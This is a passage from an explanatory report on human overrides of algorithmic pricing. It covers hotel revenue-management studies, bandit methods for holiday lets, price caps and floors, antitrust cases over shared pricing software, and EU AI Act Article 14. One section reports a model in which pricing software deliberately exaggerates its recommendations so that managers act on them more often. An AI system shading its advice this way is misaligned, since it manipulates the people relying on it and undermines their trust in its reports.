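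The researchers compared bookings on the day of a bulk acceptance with bookings the day before, using similar rooms at other hotels as a control group. The recommendation was already available the day before, so the timing of the price change probably depended on when the manager logged in, not on a shift in demand. They estimated that raising the price by one euro reduced bookings by about 1.2 per cent.

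When the researchers included bulk price changes that did not match the recommendations, the estimate changed and higher prices appeared to increase bookings, although this result was not significant at the 5 per cent level. When they analysed each hotel separately and left out the recommended price, raising the price also often appeared to increase bookings or to have almost no effect. This is the concert problem in real data, since managers tend to charge more when demand is high.

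The method assumes that the recommendation already reflects everything the manager knows about demand. The company that supplied the algorithm trained hotels to report local news, which makes the assumption more plausible. The assumption would fail for a loan officer who rejects a computer's advice because of something they learned about the applicant that isn't in the data.

The assumption may not hold fully for the hotels either. In their later paper, Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers can get more information about the best price than the algorithm has, though they rarely take the time. The two papers are easiest to reconcile if this extra information is mainly about costs, or if managers seldom act on it.

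### Why an adviser might exaggerate

The later paper uses almost 6 million daily observations to study how managers respond to recommendations. In its main sample, managers changed a price less than 1 per cent of the time when the recommendation had not changed since they last updated the price, and about 14 per cent of the time when it had moved by at least 10 per cent. When managers changed a price, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time after a large change in the recommendation.

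Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which managers have to spend time and attention on prices but the algorithm does not. A manager can ignore the recommendation, consider it briefly and copy it, or do more work and choose another price. The manager and the company that designs the algorithm both want the hotel to earn more, but the company wants more frequent price changes than the manager finds worth the effort, and it can get them by exaggerating its recommendations.

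In the model, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error. If the current price is 100 euros and the best price is 110, leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 10² = 100 units. If the algorithm truthfully recommends 110 and the manager follows the recommendation 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 90. Following a recommendation of 112 would give a loss of 2² = 4 units. But if the manager followed that recommendation 12 per cent of the time, the expected loss would fall to about 88.5.

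Managers who expect exaggeration will discount the advice. They might take a recommended rise from 100 to 112 to mean that the best price is 110. But the company cannot simply return to honest advice, because managers would then read 110 as about 108 and be less likely to act. Even managers who know that the recommendation is too extreme may copy it, since finding a better price takes more work.

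Across all nine hotels, the researchers estimate that recommended price changes were about 20 per cent larger than the algorithm's information justified. Estimates for individual hotels ranged from about 8 to 67 per cent. The researchers could not inspect the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behaviour. When managers entered their own prices, they changed them by only about 72 per cent as much as the algorithm recommended. That gap alone would imply that the recommended changes were 39 per cent too large. The researchers' estimate is lower because they attribute part of the gap to managers having more reason to enter their own price when their information contradicts the advice.

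The estimate therefore depends on the model being roughly right about why managers depart from the advice. A second version, which did not assume that the company chose the most useful amount of exaggeration, gave similar results. The main analysis also included only cases where the manager's last price had matched the recommendation, which removed any effect of earlier overrides on later advice. The exaggeration is therefore separate from the problem of misleading sales data, and a hotel could have both problems.

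### What the hotels might gain from full delegation

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to estimate what share of its mispricing loss each hotel could avoid, compared with never changing a price. With managers in charge, the hotels avoided only 1 to 3 per cent of that loss. Delegating pricing fully to an algorithm that no longer exaggerated would avoid 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel.

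This range reflects how much useful information the algorithm has at each hotel. In the model, full delegation removes the part of the loss that the algorithm's information can prevent, but not the part that only the manager's information could. At the hotel with a gain of 4 per cent, nearly all the useful information was available only to the manager. Full delegation still does better there in the model because the manager seldom uses that information.

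About 80 per cent of the estimated gain comes from changing prices more often. About 10 per cent comes from ending the exaggeration, and the other 10 per cent from saving managers the effort of processing information. Most of the loss therefore comes from managers leaving old prices in place rather than choosing worse prices than the algorithm.

Full delegation would increase hotel revenues, according to the researchers' summary on the University of Salzburg's page for *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*. This is a model prediction, since no hotel in the study tried full delegation. The gain in euros could also be small. A rough calculation in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* suggests that an average hotel with 2,000 open prices, each wrong by 7 euros, would lose about 40 euros of profit a day. A manager could reasonably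 decide that this loss is too small to justify checking every price.

Hotels might get much of the benefit without giving up overrides. If recommended prices took effect unless a manager changed them, as at Zalando, prices would keep up with demand even when the manager was busy. The company would also have less reason to exaggerate, because it would no longer need to persuade anyone to act. Garcia and colleagues did not estimate this arrangement's effect. It would work less well at hotels where managers hold most of the useful information.

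### When a different price is worth its cost

An algorithm learns little from a manager who almost always agrees with it. On an ordinary night in the earlier example, the hotel sells one fewer room for every 10 euros it adds to the price. Suppose sales vary randomly from night to night with a standard deviation of 3 rooms, and the hotel charges 100 euros on 50 nights and 102 on another 50. The expected difference in average sales is 0.2 rooms, but its standard error is 0.6, so the algorithm can't detect whether the higher price reduced sales.

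If the manager charges 120 instead of 102, the expected difference is 2 rooms, more than three standard errors. The algorithm can detect the effect of price, but the hotel earns 40 euros less on each of those 50 nights than it would at 100, or 2,000 euros in total. This loss may be worthwhile if the hotel can use the information for several years, but not if it is about to close.

According to CRA's summary of research by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, early interventions create value by improving what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most useful when they correct its errors. In their framework, a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but human review can backfire if the person's prices are too biased. CRA presents these as general findings and gives no measured gains from a company.

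Blocking overrides can therefore make forecasting errors harder to detect. If Zalando used the filter that Huelden and colleagues propose, for example, it would have fewer chances to discover that a forecast of low profit was wrong.

Managers who always replace the algorithm's price also miss information, because they never see what would have happened at that price. Chen and colleagues describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person can override an algorithm through a long series of tasks without ever learning whether the algorithm makes better decisions.

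### Can an algorithm start from prices people approved?

Small holiday lets get few bookings, so an algorithm can be slow to learn from them. Miroshnichenko estimates that a standard program would need more than 200 booked nights, or two to three years of data for a typical property. To address this, Miroshnichenko proposes the Human-in-the-Loop Gated Bandit, which starts from the property's past prices and bookings. A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. "Gated" means that a person can accept or replace each price before guests see it.

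Past prices came from an older pricing rule, so they may not resemble the ones the new program would choose. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to past nights whose prices the new program would often choose. But in Miroshnichenko's data, this correction reduced about 1,097 nights to the equivalent of only 52. Under the paper's central theorem, the correction is unnecessary if the same person approves prices under both rules and decides in the same way. The prices guests face would then supposedly have the same distribution as before.

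A simple example shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the owner accepts 80 per cent of recommendations and otherwise charges 100 euros. If the old rule always recommended 110 euros and the new program always recommends 130, the price on 80 per cent of nights rises from 110 to 130. The proof in the appendix states that equality "need not hold in general" and makes only the weaker claim that past data provide a valid starting point if both rules choose from the same set of prices and the owner approves them in the same way. The paper also treats a p-value of 0.000 as evidence that the old and new prices match, but a value that low is strong evidence that they differ.

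Even the weaker claim is doubtful when owners have private information. The model assumes that an owner's decisions depend only on facts the program also has, which rules out the concert problem. An owner who raised prices for past concerts would leave misleading data even if the same owner approved every later price.

Miroshnichenko recognises that overridden nights may be misleading and proposes giving them a weight of −0.5 in the regression. This would push the regression to fit those nights badly, whereas a positive weight below 1 would reduce their influence.

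In tests with simulated guests, starting the program with past data reduced regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, by 11.7 per cent after 50 nights and 6.4 per cent after 200, compared with starting from nothing. The study's booking records cover four years at one two-room property. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the demand model behind the tests used the same data as the program's starting estimates, which could make the method look better than it is. The tests did not compare human approval with full delegation, so they cannot show whether the owner's overrides helped the program learn.

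### Limiting people to a cap or a floor

A firm could let a manager set only a maximum or minimum price, rather than replace the algorithm's price with any other. Chen and colleagues analyse this limited override in a theoretical model. In their example, an algorithm recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager knows a nearby competitor charges $4.80 and sets a cap of $5.00. The station therefore charges $5.00. If the algorithm had recommended less than that, the station would have used its price.

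They prove that if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it receives more data, and the person's limit does not improve, the limit usually stops helping. In the hotel example, the best price on an ordinary night is 100 euros, and a price of *p* loses 0.1 × (*p* − 100)² euros of revenue. An algorithm with little data might charge 80 on half of nights and 120 on the rest, losing 40 euros each time. A cap of 95 would reduce the 120 to 95, which loses 2.50 euros, so the average loss would fall to about 21 euros.

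With more data, the algorithm might charge 99 or 101 and lose only 10 cents a night. The same cap would now force it to charge 95 and lose 2.50 every night. A cap above 101 would never take effect at this stage, so it would do no harm or good.

Chen and colleagues identify three cases in which a cap or floor can still help when the algorithm has plenty of data:

- The algorithm may not know competitors' prices. If a competitor charges close to the equilibrium price, matching that price whenever the algorithm's is higher can improve the decision.
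- The algorithm may assume the wrong relationship between price and demand, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve. A manager who simply remembers which price earned the most avoids that mistake.
- The data may contain errors. A manager's rule of thumb changes less in response to a few false sales figures than the algorithm's estimate does.

They prove conditions for each case using linear regression, a simple method that fits a line to data, but they do not test the limits at a company.

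A cap could also limit the damage in the concert problem, where the hotel's data are accurate but incomplete. If the algorithm recommends 140 euros every night, a cap of 110 would raise revenue on an ordinary night from 840 euros to 990. On concert nights, however, it would stop the manager from charging the better price of 120 euros and reduce revenue from 1,680 euros to 1,650, unless the manager could lift it. The cap would also leave the algorithm's mistaken estimate uncorrected, because the hotel would never charge 140 euros and so would never collect data on how few rooms it sold at that price.

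## How do competition law and AI law treat the power to override?

Under American competition law, firms that get their prices from the same software can be liable for price fixing even if each was free to reject those prices. Liability depends on whether the firms agreed to use the prices, and courts look for evidence of an agreement in how often and how easily the firms override them. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, but it does not list ordinary retail pricing as high-risk.

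### Can firms fix a price that none of them has to charge?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se", meaning a court does not ask whether prices rose. The agreement can be unspoken, but firms that only watch each other and arrive at similar high prices have not agreed to anything, so the kind of collusion seen in the laboratory markets would usually be legal.

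In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, hotel guests sued Atlantic City casino hotels and Cendyn, their pricing software supplier. The hotels argued that they were free to reject the software's recommendations. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), which the Federal Trade Commission joined, that this was no defence. The department pointed out that competitors may not agree on list prices, even if customers then bargain them down. Otherwise, a cartel could escape the law "by agreeing to allow some deviation".

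A shared starting price can raise what customers pay even if managers always override it. Suppose two hotels would each start at 160 dollars on their own and take off 10 per cent, charging 144. If they agree to start at 200 and still take off 10 per cent, guests pay 180, which is 36 dollars more per room.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the firms in a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Las Vegas hotels had licensed the same software from Cendyn. The licences required each hotel to pay for the software but did not limit what it could charge guests. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging extra for a late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. A hotel might also accept most recommendations because it trusts them or wants to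 save time.

The ruling in *Gibson* depends on the guests having dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software. In footnotes, the judges said that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data, and that non-binding advice would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow it. They left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding price decisions to someone else. A firm that fully delegates pricing therefore has less legal certainty than one that keeps the power to override. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

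The experiments give each side some support. Users of the same algorithm undercut each other in Normann and colleagues' markets, and constantly recommending the highest price made no clear difference in Hunold and Werner's experiment. But opening prices mattered a great deal in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, where sellers could not override their rules during play. A shared starting point may therefore matter more when overriding is difficult.

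It may also matter more in real hotel markets than in these experiments, because a hotel that overrides its algorithm to cut its price seldom wins every customer. A guest who prefers one casino may stay there despite a small discount elsewhere, so one hotel's override puts less pressure on the others.

None of this affects the Justice Department's argument, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails. Two firms that agreed to follow a collusive algorithm but kept undercutting each other would have broken the law, even if their customers paid less than they would have without the algorithm.

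### Two rulings on the same software

A district court dismissed the Atlantic City suit in September 2024, partly because the hotels still set their own prices and partly because the guests had not alleged that the hotels' data "are pooled or otherwise commingled" (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). In July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) and allowed the case to continue.

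The guests allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. They must show a "rim", an agreement that connects the hotels, and they rely mainly on circumstantial evidence. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn private data on its prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. A casino hotel with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates, because guests also gamble, so the judges saw the lack of price cuts as a sign of collusion.

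Both sides accepted that the hotels had the final say on prices. But the judges thought the complaint's account of overrides supported the guests' case. The guests allege that the hotels followed 90 per cent of recommendations and that only selected staff could override them. They also allege that Cendyn limited overrides to times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it made them. The judges added that a claim like this might well fail if the firms "routinely varied from recommended prices".

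The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happens when a manager does nothing. According to the complaint, the software uploaded its prices automatically, so recommendations that nobody looked at may count as accepted. At the nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, an ignored recommendation left the old price in place, so the same inattention would look like a decision to reject it.

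If five hotels each follow 90 per cent of recommendations, independently of one another, all five follow them together only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A 90 per cent rate therefore doesn't show that the hotels nearly always moved together. A court could learn more from what managers did when undercutting would have been profitable.

The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, describes the two appeals rulings as a split and calls pooled data a significant variable. But the courts also answered different questions, because only the Atlantic City guests still claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other. The Third Circuit found this claim plausible, but the guests still have to prove it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department official Daniel Glad stressed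 this limit in September 2026 and noted that a criminal case would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The algorithm in the experiment by Normann and colleagues used only prices that both participants could see, not private data pooled from competitors. Pooled data could make collusion easier by improving forecasts of demand, or by revealing secret discounts that competitors could then punish. The low prices in the experiment are therefore weak evidence about the effects of the kind of software the guests describe.

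### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. In August 2024 the US government sued it, alleging that landlords had agreed to share private data through the software and to use it in ways that aligned their pricing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out a settlement that RealPage accepted without admitting wrongdoing. It has three main terms on overrides:

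- RealPage may offer a feature that accepts recommended rents automatically, but only if each landlord sets its own limits, including the largest increase or decrease.
- The software may not prohibit, discourage or impede a landlord from rejecting or overriding a recommendation.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its prices, or reward its own staff for persuading them to.

With narrow exceptions, the settlement also bars RealPage from using other landlords' private data when it calculates a recommended rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage must follow these terms while the court considers whether to approve them.

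*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why a software company might discourage overrides. In its model, the company knows more about local demand than its clients do, charges them a fee, and recommends prices that they may reject. The company does not raise the average price, but its prices respond more strongly to demand than they would if firms had the same information and set prices independently.

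Suppose each of many firms has no costs and sells *a* − 2*p* + *P* units, where *p* is its own price and *P* is the average price of its rivals. In half of local markets *a* is 75, and in the other half it is 45. Firms that knew *a* and priced independently would charge 25 where demand is strong and 15 where it is weak. If every firm always followed the software, the software company would recommend 27.50 and 12.50, which also average 20. But when its rivals charge 27.50, a firm earns most by charging about 25.60, so it has a reason to override the recommendation.

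In the model, the company prevents this by threatening to withdraw its service from clients who do not comply. The less clients fear losing the service, the closer its recommendations must be to 25 and 15. The settlement's ban on discouraging overrides appears to rule out such a threat. In the model, removing the threat would reduce the software's influence on prices without lowering their average. Harrington disclosed having worked for a defendant in related private litigation, though no one connected with that litigation funded the study.

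The settlement assumes that landlords will price more independently if they can override freely. The laboratory results support this assumption when people use that freedom. But a landlord who sets limits of 5 per cent in each direction and never looks at the prices has fully delegated pricing within those limits. The evidence from hotels suggests that many busy managers would do this.

Landlords may also record in the software why they rejected a price. These records could show them which employees override well, but employees who must explain every override, and never an acceptance, have a reason to accept. The restrictions on data apply even if landlords never override, which makes them an important safeguard. Still, the American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) questions how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from helping landlords coordinate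 prices.

Some landlords have settled too. LivCor settled with nine states in June 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July. A group of states is still pursuing RealPage and three landlords, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the law firm Fenwick expects enforcers to look at how easily users can choose a different price as well as what the software recommends.

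### California's ban on coercion

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such software as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes the software from coercing another firm to adopt a recommended price, even if the firms have not agreed to fix prices.

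The law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide what counts. A threat to cut off a client who overrides too often seems more likely to count than a score showing how often the client did so. A firm may still use shared pricing software if there is no illegal agreement and no coercion.

The coercion ban protects a firm's freedom to reject a price, but software can influence prices without taking that freedom away. Sellers in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues could ignore the dashboard's warning about a "race to the bottom", but the warning still raised prices. A former Cendyn executive allegedly used the same phrase when advising hotels. A company that only gives such advice may not be coercing anyone, but the advice could still help show an agreement, as it did in the Atlantic City case.

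PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes one of the first suits under AB 325. In June 2026, drivers sued Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP, 7-Eleven and other operators, which together run more than 1,700 filling stations in the state. The drivers allege that software from Kalibrate raised petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon and diesel prices by up to 33 cents.

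The drivers say that the software "automatically adjusted prices" using shared confidential data. On this account, the case does not depend on whether station managers accepted recommendations. Harrington and Ortner note that petrol prices often change several times a day, so firms may need to automate them, whereas rents change slowly enough for a landlord to consider each recommendation. If the stations' prices did change automatically and nobody had time to override them, the right to do so would be weak evidence that the stations priced independently.

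### What Article 14 requires, and where

Competition law deals with rivalry between firms, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects people affected by an automated system. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, decide not to use it, override it, or stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

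The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It also includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing. Zalando could therefore block all its managers' price overrides without breaching Article 14. A European shop or hotel that uses pricing software must still obey competition law.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

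Article 14 assumes that a capable person with the power to override a system will reduce its risks. This assumption holds better for the child-protection staff in Allegheny County than for most of the bail judges. The article requires providers to make overseers aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, but it doesn't require a similar warning about overriding it too readily, which was the judges' main problem. It also doesn't require anyone to check whether overrides improve outcomes.
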